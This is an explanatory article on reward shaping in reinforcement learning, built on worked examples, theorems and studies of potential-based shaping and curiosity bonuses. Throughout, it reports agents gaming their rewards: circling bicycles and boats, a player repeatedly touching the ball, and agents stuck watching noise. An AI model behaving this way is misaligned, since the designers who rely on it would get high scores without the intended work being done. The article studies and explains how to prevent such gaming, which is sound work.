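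Each policy's visit counts can be treated as the coordinates of a point. For the parcel robot, the points fill a triangle whose corners are delivering, dropping and spinning forever. For any policy inside the triangle, the policies that tie with it under the task reward lie on a straight line through its point, and those that tie with it under the shaped reward lie on another. If the lines cross at an angle, they divide the area around the point into four wedges. In two of these, policies earn more than the original policy under one reward and less under the other, so each forms a reversed pair with it. Such pairs are avoided only if the lines coincide. Because returns are linear, each reward's tie lines have the same slope everywhere, so the two rewards must then rank all policies in the same order or in opposite orders. With more states and actions, flat surfaces of higher dimension replace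 the lines.

The argument needs only a small region of policies around one point, so it still applies if we exclude bad policies on the grounds that a competent algorithm won't end up with one. Skalse and colleagues proved that the result holds even when the set contains only policies within some fixed distance of the best return, however small. It also holds for policies that are almost deterministic, meaning that in every state they take one action with at least some high probability below 1.

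In the parcel example, suppose one robot delivers with probability 0.99 and drops the parcel with probability 0.01. It earns 9.94 with or without the bonus. A second robot delivers with probability 0.93 at each step and otherwise spins. It earns 9.925 under the task reward and 9.948 with the bonus of 0.3. The bonus therefore reverses the robots' ranking, but the second robot earns only 0.015 less under the task reward, so the theorem is a poor guide to how much a designer stands to lose.

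### A short list of policies

If the set of policies is finite, the wedges may contain none of them, because there are gaps between the set's points. A line can then turn slightly without passing over any point. Skalse and colleagues proved that, for any reward and any finite set in which at least two policies have different visit counts, there is another non-trivial reward that never contradicts the first but doesn't give the same ordering.

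The proof gradually changes the first reward into its negative, avoiding trivial rewards on the way. The ordering must change at some point, and because returns vary continuously, two policies have to tie before they can swap places. The reward at the first tie is the one the theorem guarantees. For example, suppose the parcel robot's spin bonus b rises from zero. Nothing changes among the three plain policies until b reaches 0.4, when dropping and endless spinning both earn 4. The shaped reward ranks those two equally at 0.4, and above 0.4 it ranks spinning, the wrong policy, higher.

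Random policies matter in practice because many training algorithms adjust action probabilities a little at a time and pass through such policies on the way. A finite environment has only finitely many deterministic policies, but comparing those alone can miss a problem. At b = 0.3, a designer who compared only the three deterministic policies would find nothing wrong.

Even with deterministic policies, a reward can be simplified only in limited ways. Skalse and colleagues examined an environment with two states and two actions, which has four deterministic policies. Reward functions can produce only 12 of their 24 strict orderings. In each of those 12, only two of the six pairs of policies can be tied without making all four equal.

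They also describe a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the robot either cleans each room or leaves it alone, a proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom never contradicts the owner's reward, but one that rewards only the attic contradicts it by ranking a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together.

The first proxy also ranks some policies in the wrong order when policies can be random. For example, one robot might clean only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten. The owner values the first robot's work at 1 and the second's at 1.9, but the proxy values them at 1 and 0.9.

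## How large must a bonus be before the best policy moves?

For a fixed environment and task reward, a small enough bonus can leave the best policy unchanged even if it isn't potential-based. We can find the limit by writing the added term as wF, where the weight w sets its size. The shaped return of a policy π is then J(π) + wB(π), where J(π) is its task return and B(π) is its expected return from F alone.

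Let π* be the best policy under the task reward, and let π be a rival that collects more from F. By switching from π* to π, the agent gives up J(π*) − J(π) in task return and gains w × (B(π) − B(π*)) from the added term. The rival overtakes when the gain is larger than the loss, which means

w > (J(π*) − J(π)) / (B(π) − B(π*))

The smallest of the rivals' ratios is the safe limit on the weight. If a rival collects no more from F than π* does, it can never overtake π*, however large the weight. The designer needs to check only deterministic rivals, because in a finite problem some deterministic policy always does at least as well as any random one.

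For the parcel robot, let F equal 1 for every spin, so that w is the spin bonus b. With γ = 0.9, spinning forever has a discounted count of 10 spins, so its return is 10b. This beats delivery, which is worth 10, when b exceeds 10/10 = 1. It beats dropping the parcel halfway, which is worth 4, when b exceeds 4/10 = 0.4. In general, spinning forever beats an immediate final reward of G when b exceeds (1 − γ)G.

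Spinning once and then delivering has the same limit as endless spinning. It earns 9 instead of 10 and collects one bonus, so its ratio is 1/1. The ratio is also 1 for any larger number of spins. Below b = 1, even one spin loses more task return than it adds in bonus, while above b = 1 every further spin increases the total reward. The best policy's task return therefore drops directly from 10 to 0 as the bonus passes 1.

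If several policies tie for best, as in the two-door house, the designer has to compare each suboptimal policy with the optimal policy that collects the most from F.

The formula also works for penalties if the penalty avoided replaces the bonus gained. *IncentRL* (Wu, Kang and Yin, 2026) penalises an agent for actions whose outcomes differ from a preferred pattern. In the paper's simplest example, the agent chooses once between two actions. The first has a reward of 1 and a penalty of log 4, or about 1.39, and the second has neither. The agent should switch to the second action when the weight on the penalty exceeds 1/1.39, or about 0.72.

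### Why a long horizon lowers the limit

The closer gamma is to 1, the smaller the spin bonus has to be.

| Gamma | Discounted count of endless spins | Spinning overtakes dropping at | Spinning overtakes delivery at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | b = 0.4 | b = 1 |
| 0.99 | 100 | b = 0.04 | b = 0.1 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | b = 0.004 | b = 0.01 |

When gamma is 0.9, delivery remains the best policy with a bonus of 0.2 per step. When gamma is 0.99, the same bonus gives endless spinning a return of 20, twice the return for delivery.

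Each spin delays the delivery by one step, which reduces the delivery's value by a fraction 1 − γ. For a delivery worth 10, the reduction is 1 when γ is 0.9 but only 0.1 when γ is 0.99, while the bonus for the spin stays the same. The robot also receives the delivery reward only once but can keep collecting the bonus.

Designers often choose a high gamma for long tasks, since otherwise discounting would shrink the final reward almost to nothing. Success is also rare in these tasks, and designers are most tempted to use shaping there. A longer distance to the goal lowers the limit on the bonus further. If gamma is 0.99 and the robot needs 100 steps to deliver, the delivery is worth only about 3.7 at the start, so a bonus of 0.037 per spin makes spinning equally good.

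The limit on the bonus also depends on how often the robot acts. Suppose an engineer makes it choose an action twice as often and adjusts gamma to keep the discount per second the same. Gamma rises from 0.9 to about 0.95 per step, and the limit falls from 1 to about 0.51. A bonus of 0.6 per spin, which was safe before, is now large enough to change the best policy.

If gamma is 1 and a time limit ends the episode after 100 steps, delaying delivery doesn't reduce the task return. With any positive bonus below 10, the best policy is to spin 99 times and deliver on the last step, assuming the robot can see a clock. The task return is still 10, even though the delay may matter to the customer.

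A tiny bonus isn't always an option either, because the agent may then learn nothing. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) describes agents that earned a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. In a version of the task with penalties, agents without the bonus never reached the goal in 20 million steps, while agents with it reached the goal within the first few thousand. A bonus weight of 0.03 worked best, and at 0.1 both tested network designs collapsed. The collapse doesn't prove that the best policy had changed, since a large bonus can also disrupt learning in other ways. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes a similar difficulty with language models, where too much weight on a secondary reward can displace the main objective.

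### How much can the robot lose?

The limit tells the designer when the best policy changes, but not how much worse the new one is. We can bound the loss without knowing either policy. Let π_w be the best policy under the shaped reward. Its shaped return is at least as high as that of π*, so

J(π*) − J(π_w) ≤ w × (B(π_w) − B(π*))

The policy that is optimal with the added term can't lose more task return than it gains from that term. If the added reward on each step, including its weight, lies between −e and e, any policy's total added reward lies between −e/(1 − γ) and e/(1 − γ), so the loss is at most 2e/(1 − γ). For a bonus between 0 and b, the total lies between 0 and b/(1 − γ), so the loss is at most b/(1 − γ).

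Wu and colleagues prove the second bound for penalties, and the same proof works for bonuses. *The Plug-in Approach for Average-Reward and Discounted MDPs* (2024) uses the same factor, 1/(1 − γ), to show that a policy optimal for one reward remains nearly optimal when that reward changes slightly.

With a spin bonus of 1.2, the bound is 12 and the loss is 10. With a bonus of 0.5, the bound is 5 but the loss is 0. Just above b = 1, the bound and the loss are both about 10, so no smaller bound of this kind could hold in general.

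These figures assume that training finds the best policy under the shaped reward. Wu and colleagues show that if the trained policy falls short of the best shaped return by ε, the bound grows by ε, though ε is unknown in a real training run. For example, with a bonus of 0.3, the robot that delivers with probability 0.05 at each step and otherwise spins has a shaped return about 4.6 below the best. It could therefore lose up to 3 + 4.6 = 7.6 in task return, and it actually loses about 6.6.

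Wu and colleagues also derive a weight that is certain to be safe. They take the smallest gap in any state between the values of the best and next-best actions. If b/(1 − γ) is below that gap, the best policy does not change. For the parcel robot, the gap is 1, the difference in value between delivering and spinning once. The rule therefore guarantees safety only for bonuses below 0.1, although the true limit is 1. With gamma at 0.99, it guarantees safety only for bonuses below 0.001, a hundredth of the true limit. The guaranteed limit is so low because the rule compares the loss from a single spin with the bonus for endless spinning.

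The bound can be just as loose in a more realistic setting. Wu and colleagues trained agents in DoorKey, a grid world in which the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At each step, they subtracted a penalty of up to about 0.07, depending on the distance to a target. If gamma was 0.99, a common choice for this environment, the bound allows a loss of 6.9, far more than the reward of 1 that an agent can earn by reaching the goal. Yet after two million steps, agents trained with the penalty succeeded 98% of the time, compared with 90.5% for those trained without it. There were only three runs of each kind, and success rates don't show whether the best policy changed, but the penalty clearly did far less damage than the bound allows.

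### Paying once instead of every time

Suppose the designer gives the robot a bonus of 1.2 for its first spin and nothing for later ones, so the state now has to record whether the robot has already spun. Gamma is 0.9 again.

| Policy | Task return | Bonus for every spin | Bonus for the first spin only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver at once | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Spin once, then deliver | 9 | 10.2 | 10.2 |
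| Spin for ever | 0 | 12 | 1.2 |

With the one-off bonus, the best policy is to spin once and then deliver, which lowers task return by 1 instead of 10. Both kinds of bonus change the best policy at b = 1, so the one-off bonus is better only above that limit. Even a one-off bonus of 1,000 lowers task return by only 1, because after the first spin the robot can gain more reward only by delivering.

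Wu and colleagues prove that as the weight on the added term grows, the best policies approach those that maximize that term, with ties broken by the task reward. The spinning example follows this pattern. Only endless spinning maximizes a bonus given for every spin. If only the first spin earns the bonus, any policy that begins with a spin maximizes it, and the best of these delivers next.

A longer horizon makes the one-off bonus less harmful. With gamma at 0.99, a bonus for the first spin changes the best policy once it exceeds 0.1, but that spin lowers the task return by only 0.1. If every spin earned a bonus of that size, the robot would never make the delivery.

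A one-time bonus for a milestone can still change which route the agent prefers, as Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*. If the designer adds a bonus of 7 for dropping the parcel halfway, the robot can collect it only once, because dropping ends the episode. But dropping now earns 11, and the robot loses 6 in task return by choosing it. With a one-time bonus of b, this loss can't exceed b.

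Wang and colleagues describe a reward of 0.2 for picking up a key as a typical hand-made bonus. Suppose a programmer gives this bonus for every pick-up in DoorKey, where the agent can also put the key down. An agent that repeatedly picks up the key and puts it down collects 0.2 every other step. If gamma is 0.99, the discounted total is about 10 at the first pick-up, while finishing the task earns at most 1. If the programmer rewards only the first pick-up, the agent collects 0.2 once and gains nothing by picking up the key again.

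*ELLA* (Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh, 2021) combines this cap with a rule that removes the bonuses when the agent succeeds. The agent follows written instructions, such as putting one object next to another, and earns a bonus for completing simpler steps that help, such as going to the first object. It can earn each bonus only once per episode. If it completes the whole task, the algorithm subtracts the bonuses on the last step, scaled up to cancel the discounting, so a successful run has the same return as it would without them. A failed run keeps its bonuses, but *ELLA* makes them small enough that the run still earns less than an optimal one.

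With the refund, the bonus can be much larger before the parcel robot's best policy changes. Suppose only delivery counts as success and the robot receives a bonus b for its first spin. Spinning once and then delivering earns 9 whatever the size of b, so it is always worse than delivering at once, which earns 10. The best alternative is to spin once and then drop the parcel, which earns b + 3.6. This beats delivering at once only when b exceeds 6.4. Without the refund, the limit on b was 1.

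### The exact condition

Comparing whole policies quickly becomes impractical, because a task with 20 states and three actions in each already has about 3.5 billion deterministic policies. Skalse and colleagues found a condition for preserving the set of optimal policies that needs only one comparison for each state and action. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* states this condition for an agent that takes an action and then follows a policy that is optimal for the task. The agent's total return, from the task reward and the added term together, must be the same for every optimal action and lower for every other action.

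For the set of optimal actions to stay the same, actions that tie on task return as optimal must also tie on the added term, and a suboptimal action must lose more task return than it gains from the added term. This is the same comparison as in the threshold formula, applied to one departure from the optimal policy at a time. Checking single departures is enough because, by the Bellman equation, if none raises the return in any state, no series of them can either.

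For the parcel robot, spinning once gives up 1 and gains b, so the bonus must be below 1 for the best policy to stay the same. We found the same limit earlier by looking at endless spinning.

Potential-based terms always pass, since they leave the gaps between actions as they were. But the condition allows the gaps to shrink, as long as they don't close, and it lets them grow without limit. Let the designer add d for delivering, h for dropping halfway and s for each spin. The totals are 10 + d for delivering, 4 + h for dropping, and s + 0.9 × (10 + d) for spinning once and then delivering. Delivery remains the only optimal action exactly when

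h < 6 + d and s < 1 + 0.1d

The designer can choose d, h and s fairly freely here. A potential-based term leaves only one choice, the starting potential φ, which fixes d and h at −φ and s at −0.1φ. Under the condition, bonuses also have to be judged together. A spin bonus of 1.2 is harmful by itself, but adding a bonus of 3 for delivery makes it safe, because delivery then earns 13 and endless spinning earns 12.

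The condition depends on how much worse each suboptimal action is, and the designer needs the optimal values of every state to calculate that. Anyone who had those values could pick the best action in each state without a bonus or training. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* therefore describes the ideal check as usually infeasible, and its practical algorithm uses the learner's own estimates instead. Too high an estimate can let through a bonus that changes the best policy. If the learner estimated the value of a delivery at 15, for example, it would set the limit on the spin bonus at 1.5 and accept the bonus of 1.2 that stops the robot from delivering.

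A designer who knows the task return of just one reasonable policy can still rule out the worst outcome, in which the optimal policy earns nothing from the task. A policy that earns nothing from the task can collect at most b/(1 − γ) from a bonus of up to b per step. If the known policy earns more than that from the task alone, no policy with a task return of zero can be optimal under the shaped reward. For the parcel robot, knowing only that dropping the parcel earns 4 is enough to rule out this outcome for any spin bonus below 0.4. The check doesn't exclude a policy that earns a little from the task and makes up the rest in bonuses.

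## What happens when a bonus pays for speed, contact or progress?

Designers give bonuses for getting closer to a goal, touching a ball or moving fast, which are more realistic than a bonus for a delivery robot that spins on the spot. Some of their agents have still ended up going round in circles.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"; Randløv, 1998) describes the balancing part. At each step, the agent received measurements of the bicycle's lean and handlebar position, and chose how hard to turn the handlebars and whether to shift its weight. The only reward was a penalty for falling over. On average, an agent fell about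 500 times before it could stay upright for 1,000 seconds.

A penalty for falling gives the agent no reason to go anywhere in particular. In their first attempts at the second part, Randløv and Alstrøm therefore added a reward for riding towards the goal, but no penalty for riding away from it. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

An agent riding a bicycle can collect a progress bonus by circling if it loses nothing for moving away from the goal. Suppose it earns 1 for every metre it gets closer to a goal 1,000 metres away. On each lap of a circle with a radius of 30 metres, it gets about 60 metres closer and about 60 metres farther away, so it earns about 60. A lap is about 188 metres long, so circling earns roughly 0.32 per metre ridden (exactly 1/π, whatever the radius), compared with 1 for riding straight at the goal. But the straight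 ride stops earning after 1,000 metres. Without discounting, the circling agent passes that total after about 3.1 kilometres and keeps earning.

With discounting, the agent can earn even more by riding almost to the goal and circling just short of it. If gamma is 0.999 per metre, circling there forever is worth about 300. Unless reaching the goal is worth more than that, the best policy under the shaped reward never gets there. The real agent circled around its starting point, which may not have been the best policy under the shaped reward but was probably easy to find for an agent that had only recently learned to balance.

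For a potential-based version, let the potential be the number of metres the bicycle has gained on the goal since the start. Without discounting, the agent now earns 1 for every metre towards the goal and loses 1 for every metre away from it, so a full lap earns nothing. If the agent gains 300 metres and then falls, the potential drops to zero and the agent loses the 300. It also loses the full 1,000 when it reaches the goal, if the goal ends the episode with a potential of zero. The shaping rewards then add up to zero in both cases, so only the task reward determines how much better it is to arrive than to fall.

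Toryn Klassen's 2016 slides on the paper by Ng and colleagues illustrate the problem with four positions in a row and a goal at the end. Each step along the row earns −1, the last step to the goal earns 100, and there is no discounting. Suppose the designer adds 3 for each step along the row towards the goal. A step forward then earns 2 and a step back still earns −1, so the agent gains 1 each time it goes forward and back. Going straight to the goal from the first position earns 106, but going forward and back 107 times earns more. Klassen's potential-based version gives the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A step forward still earns 2, but a step back now earns −4, so going forward and back loses 2, the same as with no added reward.

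### Touching a ball and hitting targets

Ng and colleagues reported a similar problem in robot soccer. Possession is important in soccer, so the designers gave the player a bonus for touching the ball. The player learned to stay beside the ball and touch it as often as possible.

Even a very small bonus for touching the ball can make never scoring the better policy. Suppose scoring is worth 1 and ends the episode, gamma is 0.99, and the player can touch the ball every other step. If the player touches it forever, the discounted number of touches is about 50, so with any bonus above about 0.02 per touch, this earns more than scoring immediately.

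Because a potential must be attached to a state and a touch is an event, the designer first has to decide what the touches were supposed to achieve. If the goal is possession, the potential could be 0.5 while the player has the ball and 0 otherwise. The player then gains nothing by repeatedly letting the ball go and taking it back. But shooting at goal brings a shaping reward of −0.5, because the player gives up the ball. The best policy stays the same, but the learner gets an unhelpful signal when it does the right thing. A potential based on how far up the pitch the ball is would avoid that.

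An agent can behave as if it had a bad bonus even when no bonus has been added. In 2016, OpenAI described an agent it had trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners using the game's own score, which players earn by hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where the targets reappeared after it hit them, and it circled there to hit them repeatedly. It scored more this way than it could have by finishing the course. If the score is the task reward, the added term is zero and circling is a good policy, so the fault lies in the task reward.

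If finishing the race had been the task and hitting targets had only earned a bonus, that bonus would have had the same flaw as the one for touching the ball. A potential-based version could instead define the potential as how far along the course the boat is. After a lap of the lagoon, the boat would be back at the same place with the same potential, however many targets it had hit.

### Paying for speed

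Rewards for speed are common in simulated locomotion, and an agent can collect them without moving in a loop. NVIDIA's *Exploring the RL problem*, a tutorial for its robot simulator, trains small wheeled robots to drive in a commanded direction. One version of the reward multiplies a robot's forward speed by its alignment, which is 1 when the robot faces the commanded direction and −1 when it faces the opposite way. The robots trained faster with this reward, but they learned to drive in reverse when the command pointed behind them, because their forward speed and alignment were both negative and the product was positive.

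Compared with a reward for forward speed alone, multiplying by alignment is the same as adding

F = speed × (alignment − 1)

A robot reversing in the commanded direction at speed 1 has a forward speed of −1 and an alignment of −1, so F is 2 and raises its reward from −1 to 1. NVIDIA points out that reversing may be what the designer wants. If it isn't, F gives a bad policy the same reward as the intended one.

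A designer could use alignment as a potential instead. The robot would gain reward by turning towards the commanded direction and lose it by turning away, and reversing would earn no more from the added term than any other policy. But if the task reward were still forward speed alone, driving forward in any direction would be optimal. A potential-based term can help a robot learn to follow commands only if the task reward already makes following them worthwhile.

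Using speed as the potential raises the same problem. Without discounting, a robot that accelerates from rest to 3 metres per second earns 3, then nothing more while it holds that speed. If it slows to a stop, it loses the 3. This shaping is suitable if speed is a hint about how to do something else. If the robot's job is to run, the task reward has to include the reward for running.

The same applies to force. If a designer rewards a legged robot for how hard its motors push, the robot can collect the reward by straining against its own joints without moving. Using force as a potential would remove the reward for steady straining, because the robot would gain reward only when the force rose and would lose as much when it fell.

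### Direct and potential-based terms on a humanoid

Designers of walking robots often give bonuses for posture, such as keeping the body upright. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) compared two ways of adding such bonuses. They trained a simulated MIT Humanoid to run and turn at commanded speeds, with its arms fixed and the agent controlling ten leg joints.

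The basic reward in every experiment was mostly for matching the commanded speed and rate of turning. The speed reward was highest at the commanded speed and fell quickly on either side, so a robot couldn't get more reward by going ever faster. A robot running 1 metre per second too fast got only about 14% of the maximum speed reward. The basic reward also included small penalties for jerky movements and for using a lot of force, and a penalty of 100 for failures such as tipping too far or colliding with itself.

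Jeon and colleagues added three terms to this basic reward, for an upright body, a body height close to 0.6 metres, and well-placed, symmetrical legs. In the direct version, the robot earned the bonus at every time step when it had the right posture. In the potential-based version, they used the same three measurements as potentials, so the robot gained reward when its posture improved and lost reward when it got worse. They tuned the weights separately for each version, then trained ten agents with each and ten more with the basic reward alone. They compared the agents only on the basic reward, which serves as the task reward here.

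All three groups ended up with similar performance. The potential-based group learned slightly faster and finished with a slightly higher return, while the group with direct bonuses finished slightly below the group with no bonuses. The groups differed most clearly in consistency. The variance between the ten runs was 0.95 with potential-based terms, 1.91 with direct terms and 2.03 with neither.

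The direct bonuses also had a stronger effect on how the robots ran. Robots with the direct height bonus kept their bodies at an average height of 0.596 metres, almost exactly the target, while those with the potential-based version ran at 0.639 metres. The designers had picked the target by hand, and the second group learned to run well without keeping to it.

But the robots trained without posture terms ran with their legs turned inward and often failed during fast turns. Both kinds of shaping corrected these problems. The direct bonuses slightly lowered the basic reward but fixed a visible fault, an improvement that the basic reward alone would not show.

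The most useful result for a designer is that changing the weights of potential-based terms had far less effect than changing those of direct bonuses. Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of one posture term at a time, from a tenth of its tuned value to ten times that value. With large direct bonuses, the robots gave up basic reward to hold the right posture. The bonus for staying upright did the most damage, because a running body naturally leans and sways.

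These terms were not quite potential-based, however. Jeon and colleagues left the learning algorithm's discount factor of 0.99 out of the shaping terms because training was unstable with it. Suppose a robot's posture improves slightly, and its potential rises from 0.900 to 0.905. With the discount factor, the shaping term is 0.99 × 0.905 − 0.900, or about −0.004, so the robot loses reward for an improvement. Without the discount factor, it gains 0.005.

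As with the parcel robot, leaving out gamma has the same effect as adding an ordinary bonus on every step, here worth 1% of the potential. The tuned weight of the upright term was 1 in the potential-based version and 5 in the direct version, so the hidden bonus had a weight of 0.01, 500 times smaller than that of the direct bonus. At ten times the tuned weight, the hidden bonus was still 50 times smaller than the direct bonus at its tuned weight. This probably explains much of why large weights did so little harm, although the formal guarantee no longer applied.

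The study tested one simulated robot, and the hand-tuned weights could have favoured either version. It gives good reason to prefer potential-based terms when it's unclear how large a bonus should be, but little reason to expect them to speed up learning much. Earlier studies of grid worlds and other simple systems reported much larger speedups.

### Rewards written by language models

Designers now sometimes ask a language model to write the added term. Wang and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a task description, asked it for a short program that computes the reward at each step, and then trained agents with that reward. Most of their tasks were small grid worlds such as DoorKey.

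One program for the 8×8 version of DoorKey added 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to collect a lot of reward by walking in circles, and it completed the task only about 5% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this reward flooding, because the steady bonus outweighs the reward for finishing.

A bonus of 0.02 per forward step can add up to more than a final reward of up to 1. The discount factor was 0.99, so an agent that walks forever, going forward on four steps in five and turning on the rest, collects bonuses worth about 1.6. Suppose it could instead finish the task in 20 steps with the same mix of forward steps and turns. Discounting reduces even the full final reward to about 0.82, and bonuses along the way add about 0.29, for a total of 1.11. Walking in circles earns more than this after about 120 steps. The agent's behaviour is therefore consistent with a change in the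 optimal policy, provided that episodes can last well beyond that.

The designer could make the bonus potential-based by using the agent's progress through the task as the potential, counting the distance to the key, then to the door and finally to the goal. An agent that walked in a circle would return to the same potential.

Other programs failed for simpler reasons. Some used the wrong numbers for some actions and so rewarded the wrong actions, and a few gave bonuses too small to make a difference.

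To repair the programs, Wang and colleagues trained an agent for 500 episodes and checked the results automatically. If the average shaped reward was above 0.5 but the agent succeeded less than 20% of the time, they warned the language model that the agent might be collecting bonuses without doing the task. The model then revised its program, up to three times. The table shows success rates at the end of training, averaged over ten runs.

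| Task | No added term | First program | Revised program | Written by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

The first DoorKey programs had an average success rate of 58.3%, but most worked either very well or hardly at all. Chance in training explained little of this difference. When Wang and colleagues trained ten agents with the same program, the standard deviation of their success rates was 0.3 percentage points, compared with 47.5 for ten different programs. Extra training didn't fix the first programs either.

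The revised programs commonly used one-time bonuses for events such as picking up the key, along with rewards for progress based on the agent's position. These terms are still not potential-based, so they aren't guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged. On LavaGap and FourRooms, agents did best with no added term, although the added terms may only have made the best policy harder to learn, without changing which policy was best.

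The contribution of the warnings themselves is less clear. When the language model received only the success rate and average reward, its revised DoorKey programs reached 68.6%. With a general list of common mistakes but no specific warnings, they reached 87.6%, so the list may account for much of the improvement.

Wang and colleagues then repeated the comparison on two tasks, this time giving the language model the list and full details of the task from the start. They tested Haiku and two stronger models, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Revision raised the average in five of the six cases, but no difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. On DoorKey, DeepSeek's first programs already reached 99.5%, so there was almost nothing to repair.

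The warning could also do harm. An agent that has learned to fetch the key but hasn't yet found the goal also has a high shaped reward and a low success rate, although it may be on the right track. In a test with only three runs of each kind, removing the warning raised success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%.

The problem was worse with HalfCheetah and Hopper, two simulated robots that learn to run and hop. These tasks have no finish line, so the software recorded every episode as a failure, even though HalfCheetah's average reward was in the thousands. The warning appeared after every check, so the language model kept removing useful parts of the reward. Wang and colleagues replaced the check with a test of whether the return was rising or falling. This stopped the false warnings, but the revised programs still did no better than the first ones.

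### When finishing stops the income

The bonuses for the bicycle, the soccer player and the DoorKey agent had the same three flaws. The agent could earn the bonus repeatedly for the same progress, it lost no reward when it undid that progress, and it stopped earning the bonus once it finished the task.

Fixing one of these problems doesn't always fix the others. If the DoorKey designer rewards each square only once, walking in circles no longer earns anything, but the agent may still visit every square before it goes to the goal. Penalizing the agent for going back stops it from profiting from a loop, but if it also gets a bonus for every step, it can stand still to prolong the episode. A potential-based term prevents all three problems because the agent loses what it has gained whenever it goes back or the episode ends.

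How a recurring bonus affects the agent depends on what ends the episode. The standard reward for Hopper includes a bonus for staying alive, which the robot stops receiving when it falls. This encourages the agent to avoid falling, as the designer wants. In DoorKey, success ends the episode, so the same kind of bonus would give the agent a reason to avoid succeeding.

This may also be why direct bonuses did much less damage to the humanoid than to the bicycle. The humanoid had no goal to reach, so it couldn't earn more by delaying its arrival. Large posture bonuses did make it run worse, but it could collect them while running. The penalty of 100 and the loss of future reward both discouraged falling.

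## Can a curiosity bonus be made safe?

In the bicycle and soccer examples, the designers knew roughly what progress looked like, even if they rewarded it badly. In other tasks, the designer can't say in advance which steps will help. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb ladders, get past a skull and fetch a key before scoring any points. An agent that presses buttons at random almost never gets that far, so the training algorithm has almost no scores to learn from.

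A common remedy, called intrinsic motivation or curiosity, is to reward the agent for reaching situations that are new to it. The designer doesn't need to know anything about the task, and an agent that keeps looking for new situations may eventually find the real reward.

With the simplest curiosity bonus, the agent receives α/n on its nth visit to a state, where α sets the size of the bonus. Counting visits works badly when the states are screen images, because exactly the same image rarely appears twice. Some methods therefore measure surprise instead, by training a neural network to predict what the agent will see next and using the size of the network's error as the bonus.

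Random network distillation, which Burda and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses two neural networks. The first has random weights that never change, and it converts each image into an arbitrary list of numbers that is always the same for that image. The second learns to reproduce these lists for the images the agent has seen. The bonus is the second network's error, which is small for familiar kinds of image and large for unfamiliar ones.

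None of these bonuses is potential-based. They depend on what the agent has already seen as well as its state, so the same step can earn a lot early in training and almost nothing later. The agent also earns the bonus for being somewhere new and loses nothing when it leaves.

### How curious agents go wrong

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2018 experiment in which Burda and colleagues put a screen of randomly changing images in a simulated maze. The agent earned a bonus for prediction errors, and it stayed to watch the screen. No network can learn to predict random images, so the bonus never fades, and watching the screen is like spinning for a constant bonus. A programmer who trained an agent to play Pokémon had the same problem without adding a screen, because the game's images of bushes were noisy enough to cause it.

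Random network distillation is less prone to this because its second network has to match a fixed output for each image rather than predict the next image. But it can still draw agents into danger. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents that had used up the easy novelty began to take risks, a behavior known as "dancing with skulls". Dangerous situations probably stay novel longer because the agent rarely survives long enough to get used to them.

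A bonus for counting visits can also make an agent delay reaching its goal. Suppose the agent has just arrived on a square for the first time, one step from a goal worth 1, with gamma at 0.995 and α at 0.025. Waiting one step reduces the goal's discounted value by about 0.005. Staying on the square for a second, third and fourth visit earns about 0.0125, 0.0083 and 0.0063, each more than the delay loses. With gamma at 0.99 and α at 0.005, the first wait loses 0.01 and earns only 0.0025, so the agent does better by going straight to the goal.

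### Taking the bonus back at the end

A smaller α would stop the dawdling, but it would also weaken the incentive to explore. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method called potential-based intrinsic motivation, in which the agent receives its bonuses as usual until the last step of the episode, when the algorithm takes them all back. Discounting makes a later penalty count for less, so the algorithm scales it up, subtracting F/γᵏ for a bonus F received k steps before the last one.

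Suppose the parcel robot has a limit of four steps, gamma is 0.9, and spinning earns a novelty bonus of 1.8 the first time, 0.9 the second and 0.6 the third. A robot that spins three times and then delivers collects 1.8 + 0.81 + 0.486, or about 3.1 after discounting. On the last step, it loses

1.8/0.9³ + 0.9/0.9² + 0.6/0.9 ≈ 4.25

Discounted by 0.9³, this is again 3.1, so the robot has gained nothing from spinning.

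| Policy | Task return | With the plain bonus | With the bonus taken back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver at once | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Spin once, then deliver | 9 | 10.8 | 9 |
| Spin three times, then deliver | 7.3 | 10.4 | 7.3 |
| Drop halfway | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Spin until the limit | 0 | 3.4 | 0 |

With the plain bonus, the best policy is to spin once before delivering. Taking the bonus back makes the added term sum to zero on every run, so every policy's return is again its task return. The end state's potential is zero in Grześ's repair, but here it takes whatever value cancels that run's bonuses.

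The method only works if episodes end. Without the step limit, a robot that spins forever never reaches the last step and keeps its bonuses. If the bonuses keep shrinking in the same way, they total about 4.6, so endless spinning ranks above dropping the parcel. The method also requires that no bonus depend on what the agent does later. Most curiosity bonuses meet this condition, but "empowerment", which rewards states where the agent's actions strongly influence what comes next, does not.

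Forbes, Gupta and colleagues argue that a bonus that is later cancelled is useful because of the delay. The bonus guides the agent straight away, but the agent takes much longer to learn that the bonus is worth nothing in the end. By then, it may have found the real reward.

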